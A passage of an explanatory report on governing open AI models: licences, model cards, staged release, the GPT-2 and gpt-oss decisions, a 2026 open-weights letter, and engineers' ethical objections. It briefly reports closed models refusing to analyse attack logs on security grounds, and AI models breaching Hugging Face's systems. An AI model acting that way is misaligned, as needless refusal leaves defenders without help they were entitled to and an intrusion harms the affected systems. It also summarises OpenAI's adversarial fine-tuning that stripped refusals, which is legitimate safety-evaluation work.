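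Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright can enforce licence restrictions on model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and weights are produced by automated training, so courts may decide that nobody holds copyright in them. The restrictions would then bind users only if they had agreed to them as a contract. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without drawing users' attention to them.

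Enforcement also depends on detecting violations. Existing tools can scan a company's code and find that it uses a particular face-recognition model, but they can't tell whether the code sorts holiday photographs or identifies protesters. McDuff and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper that tools for tracking compliance are severely lacking, and note that nobody has tested these clauses in court. A university group with a popular model may never learn of a violation, and if it does, it may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

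A developer who used an ordinary open-source licence cannot tighten it later. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) proposes licences that would let the developer add restrictions, require users to update, or withdraw permission altogether. In its example, a developer publishes a model that analyses how people move in order to prevent accidents at work, then learns that others are using it for mass surveillance. She could ban that use if the ban applied to everyone and gave users time to comply. Gagnon and colleagues acknowledge that the change would probably not reach every downstream copy. Companies might also hesitate to build on a model they could lose at a month's notice.

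### Objections, and the case for partial deterrence

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to control their software, declared RAIL licences nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. *RAIL*, reposted by wxie (2026), summarises the central argument that any licence that denies users their freedom is unethical by definition. This will persuade only people who already accept Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. A more practical objection is that a developer who can forbid surveillance can also forbid union organising or criticism of the developer, and users have no vote on which restrictions a licence includes.

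Licences that prohibit particular uses do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which forbids discrimination against any field of endeavour, even an unpopular one such as crime prediction. A maintainer whose project loses the open-source label may also lose contributors and users whose employers approve only standard licences.

The restrictions can also be vague. If a licence forbids text that "disparages" people, a harsh restaurant review arguably breaches it by disparaging the chef. Many licences forbid any violation of national law, so a journalist who used a model to write an article that her government had banned would breach the licence as well. *Open RAIL M Unclear* asks whether the drafters were mainly expressing ethical concern or really trying to stop unethical uses. The people who choose these licences often lack legal help. One of the four adopters McDuff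 and colleagues interviewed for their 2024 paper said that licensing was "not our expertise".

Licences may also be incompatible. The GPL, which covers the face-swapping project, forbids developers to add restrictions when they pass the code on, whereas OpenRAIL requires them to. A developer who needs components under both may have to replace one. If she combines components under two RAIL licences, she will probably have to follow the stricter rule wherever the two differ.

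The usual defence of licence restrictions is that they can be worthwhile even if they stop only some people. A bank's lawyers, for example, will heed a restriction that a fraud gang ignores. There is some evidence for this among AI developers. The researchers who published models without refusals were careful people with reputations to protect, and they held back five models because they had doubts about the original developers' terms.

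Many harmful uses come from organisations that have procurement offices and can be sued, such as police departments that buy crime-prediction software and the companies that supply it. A licence is much less useful against a teenager making deepfakes of a classmate. Nobody can say how many uses licences have prevented, because an organisation that reads the terms and chooses another model usually leaves no record.

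A licence may also make developers too comfortable about releasing a model. McDuff and colleagues argue that without restricted licences, developers often have to choose between releasing a model freely and not releasing it at all. A weakly enforced licence could do more harm than good if it persuades a worried developer to publish a dangerous model.

### How many model cards describe risks

A model card is a document published with a model that states its intended uses, limits and known risks. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face provides a template with a section for bias, risks and limitations. This section is optional, and nearly all developers leave it blank.

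For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 (14%) had a section related to risk. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the template's request for details in place, and others only referred to another card. That left 9,668 cards (2.1% of the total) with real information about risk, and many of those contained text copied from one another.

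A month earlier, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues used a different method in *Responsible AI in the OSS* and found almost the same share. Of 456,545 models that were ready to use, 2.2% had a description of risks or limitations and 15.9% had any reported evaluation of performance. Studies that don't remove placeholder text can produce much higher figures.

More recent counts are harder to interpret. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a safety risk assessment for 9.76% of about 98,000 models. It also found no model that stated its intended use, which is hard to believe, so its automated extraction probably missed a lot. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the 500 most downloaded models. That is far better than the average, although a field may contain only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content". Within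 this group, the more popular models did not have fuller documentation. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many more safety terms than Qwen.

The risks that developers do mention in model cards are mostly technical, such as bias and unreliable outputs. Rao and colleagues compared them with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents but were underrepresented in the cards. The database relies on news reports, which favour dramatic cases. The gap is still surprising because malicious use was the most common worry in University College London's survey of researchers. People seem much less likely to describe how someone could misuse their own model than to name misuse as a danger of AI in general.

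### Who writes about risk, and why others do not

Chakraborti and colleagues applied logistic regression to 7,092 models with open training data. This method estimates how each characteristic changes the odds that a model card describes risks, holding the others constant. The odds were about 2.5 times as high for models whose developers reported an evaluation. If a card without a reported evaluation had a 5% chance of describing risks, a similar card with one would have about a 12% chance. Larger teams were also more likely to describe risks, while people who had published many models were less likely to. Cards for medical and financial models were no more likely than others to describe risks, though mistakes in these fields can be especially harmful.

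Competition seemed to discourage disclosure. Chakraborti and colleagues examined 789 of the models that had entered Hugging Face's main leaderboard, which ranked language models by test scores. A one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy roughly halved the odds that a model's documentation described risks, and companies were also less likely to describe them. Only about 69 of the models had documentation that described risks, few for an analysis with more than 20 variables. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because a developer competing for first place has little reason to advertise faults.

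In *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 17 developers in the United States and Europe explained how they documented generative models. One asked why anyone would "want to share their weaknesses". Another, at a start-up, thought bias and false statements could be measured, but his company put efficiency first because efficiency sold. Developers with copyrighted training data described it only vaguely, to avoid legal trouble.

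Even conscientious developers got little response to their documentation. One had written at length about ethical considerations but never received feedback on the section about bias. Another said his users skipped the documentation and asked him questions on Discord.

Some developers did not know how to assess risk. One chose to measure what was easiest to quantify, and considered bias and toxicity "way too hard". The most detailed risk section came from a team whose company had an ethics group to test the model and help write the text. Most developers have no such group, since individuals published about 88% of the models that Chakraborti and colleagues counted.

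Developers can also leave responsibility to one another, as happens elsewhere in the AI supply chain. One interviewee in Tang and colleagues' study acknowledged that his model might treat men and women differently, but saw no need to report it because the training data was public. He assumed somebody else might be checking.

Helping developers write model cards may solve part of the problem. *RiskRAG* (2025) presents a tool that suggests risks and remedies based on other model cards and reports of real incidents. Developers who tried it said that they usually focused on technical documentation and overlooked risk, and that the suggestions were enlightening. In a later test, the tool helped people identify risks and think of ways to reduce them. However, developers may paste in the suggestions without reading them, which would fill the empty sections with more boilerplate.

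Better model cards would mainly help honest users. A hospital can reject a model if its card shows poor performance on older patients. A paragraph on fraud will not deter someone who is planning to commit it, and may help them.

### Rules about help, access and removal

Maintainers can also make rules about how they treat users. Refusing to give advice and banning people, as the face-swapping project did, works only if users need help and reveal what they are doing. Such rules also need a community to enforce them, which most models lack. Chakraborti and colleagues found that about 86% of projects had never received a proposed change from an outside contributor.

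Communities enforce the rules their members care about. Participants in Hugging Face's leaderboard watched closely for models trained on the test questions, and moderators flagged suspicious entries, but nobody had to describe a model's risks to enter. A leaderboard could easily require a completed risk section, although developers might respond with a few meaningless sentences.

Gating requires people to meet a condition, such as accepting terms or getting the developer's approval, before they can download a model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model with published training data, is behind a gate on Hugging Face that records each user's acceptance of a use policy. This deals with the objection that users never agreed to anything. But the weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and share them for any purpose, and Chae and colleagues think such a licence often overrides a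 separate policy. People can also get a copy from another user without going through the gate.

Removing a model has similar limits. In April 2024 Microsoft published WizardLM 2 on Hugging Face under the Apache licence, then quickly deleted it because the model had not gone through the company's toxicity testing. Gagnon and colleagues point out that people had already copied and reshared the model, and that Microsoft could not withdraw their permission to use it.

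| Tool | What it can stop | Cost to the maintainer | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with use restrictions | Forbidden uses by organisations that read and respect licences | Loss of open-source status, conflicts with other licences, expensive lawsuits | A few known cases of compliance; downstream projects rarely keep the terms; no court has tested them |
| Model card | Accidental harm by people who read it | Time, testing and perhaps some users | Risk suggestions helped people in a trial; little reason to expect an effect on deliberate misuse |
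| Refusing support and banning users | Misuse by people who need help and admit their purpose | Moderators' time and arguments with users | Mostly maintainers' own accounts |
| Gated download | Some casual or anonymous downloads | Fewer users, and more work if someone must approve requests | It can record consent; its effect on misuse is unknown |
| Removal from a hub | Easy access to the model | Loss of legitimate users and a continuing search for copies | About one in ten of the models Civitai banned visibly resurfaced on Hugging Face |

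Some of these tools work better together. The publisher of a voice-cloning model could write a licence that forbids copying a voice without consent, and make users accept it before they download the model. A fraudster would accept the licence and ignore it, but a film studio would probably be more careful, because an actor's lawyer could later ask to see the record of its acceptance.

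## How concern about risk enters release decisions

Licences and model cards matter only after a developer has decided to release a model. Developers can choose among several degrees of access, and concern about misuse is one factor in that choice.

### Degrees of access

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone | Publish a newer version | OpenAI's gpt-oss models |
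| Gated weights | People who accept terms or get approval | Turn away new applicants | Apertus 1.5 |
| Public access through an app or API | Anyone with an account, usually for a fee | Filter requests, ban users, change the model or switch it off | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| Access for selected users | Partners the developer has chosen | The same, with far fewer users to watch | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
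| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The same, before any outsider depends on the model | Early versions of Mythos Preview |

A team unsure of a model's risks has good reason to start with few users, because it can widen access later but can't recall published weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the inability to recall weights as the reason open models carry different risks from closed ones.

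Staged release widens access in steps. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), an OpenAI report, says the time between versions lets researchers analyse the risks and benefits as the models get larger.

Outside scrutiny is a reason to release more. People who download the weights can study what happens inside a model, which an API usually doesn't allow. A company can invite outsiders to test a closed model, but it chooses the testers and the terms.

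Competition can push a company toward or away from releasing a model for free. A company that earns its money by selling access has a reason not to give its best model away, but it may want to offer a free model if it is losing users to a free rival.

### Marginal risk in numbers

Developers who favour release often argue that the marginal risk is small, because people can already do the same harm with existing tools. Suppose a start-up has trained a model that is good at finding security flaws, and is deciding whether to publish the weights. It expects 10,000 people to try to break into small businesses with the model over the next year, about 3% of them to succeed, and each break-in to cost the victim $50,000. That makes 300 break-ins and $15 million in total damage.

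The start-up points out that the same people would otherwise use an existing free model, and 2% of them would succeed. That would mean 200 break-ins, so the release adds only 100, which would cause $5 million in damage. The start-up also expects $7 million in benefits, because businesses can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. On these figures, the benefits exceed the added damage, so the start-up should publish.

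But suppose the existing model is awkward to install, and 3,000 of the 10,000 attackers would not have bothered with it. Without the release, there would be 7,000 attempts and 140 break-ins. The release would then add 160 break-ins, or $8 million, and the start-up should not release the weights.

In general, let *N* people attack with the new model, of whom *x* would not have tried without it. If the success rates are *q₁* with the new model and *q₀* with the old one, and each success costs *L*, the added harm is

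*L* × (*N q₁* − (*N* − *x*) *q₀*).

In the example, harm and benefit are equal when *x* is 2,000, so the decision depends on whether the new model attracts more than 2,000 people who would otherwise have done nothing. No test of the model's abilities can show that. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a similar gap in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the study behind OpenAI's 2025 release. They measured risk only by test scores, although other factors, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune, might also matter.

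Developers often add that a rival will soon publish something just as good. If that happens after three months, the start-up's release makes a difference for only a quarter of the year. The added harm falls from $8 million to $2 million, but the benefits also fall, from $7 million to $1.75 million, so the start-up still shouldn't publish. The start-up's own reward for being first, such as publicity and investment, may not shrink.

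Rare disasters can outweigh all these figures. If the release also added a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would rise by $100 million. Nobody can estimate such a probability well, so laboratories test models on biology and debate how to interpret the scores.

### GPT-2 and the researchers who objected

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but published only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It also wanted researchers to discuss when to hold back their work.

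CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity by withholding GPT-2, and that many thought the decision damaged academic openness and made the results harder to check. It says people who worked on AI policy mostly approved of the attempt to set a norm, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

Some of the debate over releasing GPT-2 was tentative. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the website of the research group fast.ai, argued for release because that side had received little careful thought, but left open whether OpenAI was wrong. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded to a public appeal to release the model, and criticised the near-universal assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

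In May, OpenAI announced that it would release the model in stages. It published the medium version that month, the large version in August and the full version in November. In August, OpenAI said that misuse of the large version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change the plan.

In November OpenAI reported that partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The medium version scored 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the full one 6.91. OpenAI was more inclined to publish the full version because it scored only 0.19 higher than the large one. This is a marginal-risk argument, in which the existing tool was the large version that OpenAI itself had released in August. The full version scored 0.84 higher than the medium one, an increase more than four times as large.

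The other findings were mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. A detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered that rate too low to rely on detection alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which would be expected either if the staged release had worked or if GPT-2 had never been dangerous.

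Other researchers copied GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, two master's students with no experience in language modelling said they had published their version because, if they could build one, many others could too, and because such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he too had copied GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to. He still disagreed with much of OpenAI's reasoning, but came to think that researchers should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody builds something truly dangerous. His copy had also turned out to be weaker than the smallest official version, so he gave up little by keeping it private.

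Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded GPT-2's gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the fanfare served a purpose, because the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a similar model at about $20. He quoted an essay in which Clark, by then at Anthropic, compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

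### EleutherAI's case for release

Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who aimed to build and publish a model like GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a commercial API. EleutherAI's members favoured release even though they took the risks of AI seriously, and the blog post explaining their plan called AI safety possibly the most important problem to work on.

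One of their reasons was to enable research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires access to the weights, and some abilities appear only in large models, which few universities could afford to train. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so they thought models of that size were safe enough to study, and they wanted the research done before more dangerous models were built.

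They also thought secrecy had already failed. In their view, more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. They expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them. Leahy told VentureBeat that the trend would not be "meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not".

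Finally, they argued that withholding language models would not fix society's vulnerability to propaganda. They called such models a "Photoshop for text" and wanted people to study attacks that use them and develop defences.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about the worst 1%. In the start-up example, this means assuming that newcomers do almost no damage. That is plausible for state propaganda, since a government can train its own model, but much less plausible for sexual deepfakes, where many offenders are unskilled.

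EleutherAI said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), because nobody could know what it might be capable of. That limit was more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and EleutherAI gave no rule for models in between.

### GPT-4chan

In a notorious 2022 experiment, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning expert with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J model on 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, according to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022). The board was known for racist and hateful posts. Kilcher then let the model post there, and it produced over 30,000 messages that were not labeled as coming from a bot. He made the decision alone and described the experiment as a prank.

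Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and political scientist Rob Reich organised a public letter condemning Kilcher. By July 5 it had 360 signatories. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* lists DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among their employers. The signatories accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic posts, such as detecting them, but objected to Kilcher using his model to deceive people. They also regretted that the field still had no shared norms for responsible release, three years after OpenAI had tried to start some with GPT-2.

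The letter is good evidence that researchers in very different jobs can agree on a clear case. It is weaker evidence of how they would act when they have something to lose, because most signatories risked nothing by criticising Kilcher. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected to a mass condemnation of a single independent researcher.

### OpenAI's open-weight models of 2025

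After GPT-2, OpenAI kept the weights of its main language models private for several years. According to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, OpenAI promised an open model soon after DeepSeek released its free one, which suggests that competition mattered. Sam Altman, the chief executive, postponed the model in June 2025 because of an unexplained research result. In July he postponed it again for more safety tests, as also recorded in OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on August 5.

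OpenAI set out to determine whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In biology, "High" capability means that a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, took the role of an attacker. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it further on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises. The attacker they imagined had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

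OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 once, by a single point, and otherwise scored lower. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. On hacking it scored below o3, and neither model could break into a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either biology or hacking.

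Wallace and colleagues judged that OpenAI's model would add little risk to that already posed by rival open models. They had not retrained the rivals as they had OpenAI's model, so the rivals' scores probably understated their danger, which would make the added risk even smaller. But they warned that a series of releases could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level, even if no single release was a clear leap.

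The argument that a release does not "significantly advance" the frontier has a weakness, because ten such releases can together advance it a long way. If every developer counted even small harms in full and weighed them against the benefits, a series of justified releases would also be justified as a whole. That reasoning fails when developers treat a small increase as no increase. By July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, was close to the best American ones.

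OpenAI also asked outsiders to check its method. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's own table shows eight. METR was most dissatisfied with the definition of High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not tell METR what they were. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the model came to those thresholds or what result would have stopped the release.

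METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and had one passage removed. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made the opposite choice in April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, announced that the model would not be generally available. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that the same skill could help defenders or attackers, and gave access only to a few organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

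Before letting employees widely use an early version of the model in February, the company spent 24 hours testing whether it might damage internal systems. This was the company's first such review.

Anthropic held the model back because of concerns about hacking, although the restriction was not required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under that policy, it had examined weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and had judged catastrophic risk to be low. The company probably did more than its rules required, and those rules probably left out the most pressing danger.

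Nine weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it shared an underlying model with the new Claude Mythos 5, which remained restricted to selected users. Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that this would also affect some legitimate work. GPT-2 had taken nine months to go from partial to full release. Anthropic moved faster but kept the weights private, so it could still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model.

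Whether nine weeks was long enough depends on how quickly the partners repaired their software and how soon other developers caught up. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for a later version, still warns that making models this capable generally available "comes with risks". Commercial motives are hard to rule out, because the restriction advertised how powerful the model was, as critics had said about GPT-2. But it also delayed sales of a product that Anthropic later priced at twice the level of its previous best model.

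### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The success of Kimi K3 led some American officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first version (Nvidia, 2026) had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI joined within days. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by August 2, and a later version of the letter (Microsoft, 2026) has about 270.

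The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small firms use advanced AI cheaply, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They accept that nobody can recall published weights or easily trace modified versions. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

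A recent incident supported their case. After OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's systems that month, closed commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, and Hugging Face used open models instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, published a reply on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals or foreign armies. He proposed keeping powerful chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs, and requiring safety tests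 for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access and competition but doubted that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years at best.

Both sides may be right about different dangers. The signatories draw mainly on software, where a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes repair it within days, but people can't be made immune to a biological threat that quickly. A more practical disagreement is about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for a demonstrated harm is reasonable for a product the maker can withdraw, but it is a poor rule for published weights,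 which can't be withdrawn, if the harm could be catastrophic. But tests can cost small developers a lot and find little, which is presumably why Amodei supports exempting less capable models.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, explains why Mozilla signed. He argues that a laboratory can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. This is convincing for a state with its own laboratory, but less so for a fraudster who would open an account to use the best closed model, since the company could then detect and ban him. How much the ban achieves depends on how much worse the free alternatives are, which is again a question of marginal risk. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restrictions might favour large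 AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

Financial interests explain some of these positions. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model people run. Krikorian writes that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn only about 4% of the revenue, which gives sellers of closed models revenue to protect. Amodei's proposed action against distillation would also protect Anthropic's business. But OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and they signed the letter. Signing required little of them because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

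All the signatories are organisations, so the letter can't show what engineers and open-source contributors think. The Linux Foundation's signature counts once, however many contributors to its projects agree with the letter. Stack Overflow also signed, although the users it polled in 2025 were split on whether open-source AI is a security risk.

### Whether staff concerns changed a release

Concern about misuse clearly influenced several of these decisions. It is much harder to show that staff views, rather than commercial or legal reasons, changed the outcome. Showing this would require a record of what the company had planned, who objected, and what it did next, with no new law or competitor appearing at the same time. Companies rarely publish such records. Outside pressure is easier to identify, as when Civitai banned models of real people after demands from payment companies.

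Anthropic describes a formal process in which specialists write up what a model can do, the company asks for internal feedback, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement about risk. This gives employees a chance to influence the risk assessment, but the existence of the process does not show that anyone has used it to change a release. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of test results, and employees ran those tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether those employees had to persuade their managers or everyone agreed at once.

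At OpenAI in 2025, safety researchers' work counted in favour of release. Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The July delay is better evidence that safety work affected the schedule, since the model came out more than three weeks after Altman asked for more time. Safety is a convenient excuse when a product is late for other reasons, but the detailed tests OpenAI published make that less likely here.

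Leahy's decision in 2019 is the clearest case of a safety argument reversing a planned release. He had announced his plan, he explained why he changed his mind, and he had no employer, customers or shareholders to consider.

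## What engineers do when they object, and what stops them

Connor Leahy answered to nobody when he decided to keep his copy of GPT-2 private, but an engineer who objects to her employer's project has a manager, a contract and often a mortgage, and the project may go ahead despite her objection. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system that someone wanted them to work on, and what they did about it.

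The team advertised its survey on Twitter, programmers' message boards, Stack Overflow's blog, chat channels about software ethics and at a developers' meetup. Between May and August 2022, 115 people answered, and 21 of them also gave interviews averaging about 40 minutes. Respondents had been writing code for an average of 17 years. Most were men, and most lived in North America or Europe. The survey covered software of every kind, though most interviewees were building "smart" machines. Only one currently worked for a large technology company.

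The survey shows what people object to, but not how common objections are, because respondents chose whether to take part. Military uses came up most often (17 people), ahead of privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Five of the 17 had worked on navigation for autonomous drones, and others on training simulations or logistics for armed forces. Contracts of this kind have also led to staff protests at larger companies. The privacy complaints were most often about tracking people's location. Among those who objected to advertising, one engineer had to get around spam filters, and another had to tell shoppers that an item was almost sold out when it wasn't. Four people had worked on systems for monitoring employees, such as one that recorded how well grocery stockers stayed on task. Only four people mentioned the environment, three mentioned lost jobs and three mentioned inequality.

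University College London's respondents worried most about what other people might do with AI, whereas Widder and colleagues' respondents mostly objected to what their own employer or client wanted the software for.

### From a bug to the whole business

Widder and colleagues sorted the concerns into four scopes, according to how much of the employer's plans each one called into question.

| Scope | Example | What would have resolved it | What happened |
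|---|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a simulation used for crane safety | Correcting the data | The employer investigated and found the mistake |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that would have wrongly denied some people insurance | Checking properties near a boundary again | The client refused, and the engineer quit |
| A product | A model to find customers likely to take on debts they couldn't sustain | Cancelling the project | The consultant left, and expected the project to fail |
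| The organisation's purpose | Fraud prevention at a payday lender | Closing the business | The engineer thought it pointless to raise |

The engineers with wider concerns had a harder time, mainly because they were asking their employers to give up more. Fixing a bug gives the employer the product it already wanted. Changing a feature costs money and may annoy a client, but the employer keeps the product. Someone who objects to the product itself is asking the employer to give up the revenue from it, and someone who objects to the company's purpose has nothing to offer in exchange. The engineer at the payday lender expected that if he told the founders to shut down or he would leave, they would reply, "Alright, leave, I guess."

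The same engineer reported the crane error and the insurance problem, so his persuasiveness probably doesn't explain why the outcomes differed. One would expect any crane firm to listen after several fatal or near-fatal accidents, and he recalled that high-profile accidents had put everybody on edge. In the insurance case, he had a personal reason to care because he had lost belongings in a flood. He suggested that the software return "maybe" for properties near a boundary so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn.

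Scope does not explain every outcome, though. One machine-learning researcher thought that every use of facial identification, which works out who is in a picture, was problematic. He persuaded his managers to switch the project to verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. This was a large change to the product, but verification was easier to build, and he argued that the team was too short-staffed for the original plan. Having an easier alternative may matter as much as the scope of the objection. Widder and colleagues did not count how many concerns of each scope ended well, so the evidence for the pattern comes from individual cases like these.

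### Fixing, bargaining, refusing and quitting

Widder and colleagues found responses ranging from quiet technical fixes to walking out. They counted the concerns but not the responses, so they give no totals for how many people refused or resigned.

Engineers who proposed a technical fix still needed someone to approve the work. One engineer's boss wanted an app to track workers at all times, even though most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed turning off the tracking whenever they left the work site. His boss agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work.

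Others bargained, usually by describing an ethical problem as a business one, as the facial-recognition researcher did. This can work, but managers who drop a feature because the team is short of staff have not agreed that it was wrong, and they may bring it back once they have hired more people.

Some engineers refused covertly. One who had to get around spam filters deliberately built a poor system, and another pretended to do the work. Covert refusal protects the engineer's salary, but managers never learn that anyone objected. It would also be dangerous in software that patients or drivers depend on.

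Senior people at firms with many projects could more easily refuse openly, because they could ask for a different project. One respondent's company let anybody decline military work. A man who worked on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him because he wasn't going to do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

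Resignation was usually a last resort. Many people found it easier to turn down a job than to leave one, although one of them missed "the big bag of money". Engineers who wanted to leave an industry could find it hard because their experience appealed mostly to other companies in that industry, as it did for a developer of war-fighting simulations. One interviewee considered moving to another state because so many local employers had defence contracts.

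Very few tried legal channels. One man began collecting documents about a system he thought would break the rules, intending to take them to the FBI, but he never did.

### Money, visas and friendly bosses

Many software engineers felt they couldn't afford to object, even though their high pay and ease of finding work should put them among the employees best able to do so. They mentioned children, high prices and medical conditions. Those who had acted often had savings, no debts, parents who would take them in, or in one case the life insurance money from a father's death.

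Immigrants on employer-sponsored visas had less freedom. An interviewee explained that Indians in the United States on H-1B visas who lose a job often have to find another quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. Others feared for their reputations. After one interviewee raised a concern in the aid sector, a director said he couldn't fire someone under contract, but the sector was small and the interviewee's career in it was pretty much over.

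Hostile managers discouraged people from objecting, but so did friendly ones, because some respondents found it harder to complain to a boss they liked. One interviewee said remote work had helped him object because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

Employers' finances mattered too. One interviewee's former employer had sold user data to advertisers when it badly needed revenue. Consultants also risked losing future work if they offended a client. Interviewees thought objections had a better chance in government and non-profit work, though charities can also put their donors' wishes first.

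Objecting also harmed people's health. The engineer in the insurance case, who left more than one job over ethical concerns, once vomited in the car park before work. The consultant on the debt project spent weeks in bed with depression. Both described these events afterwards, and people tend to remember themselves favourably, but few would invent such details to look good.

### Confidentiality and the Right to Warn letter

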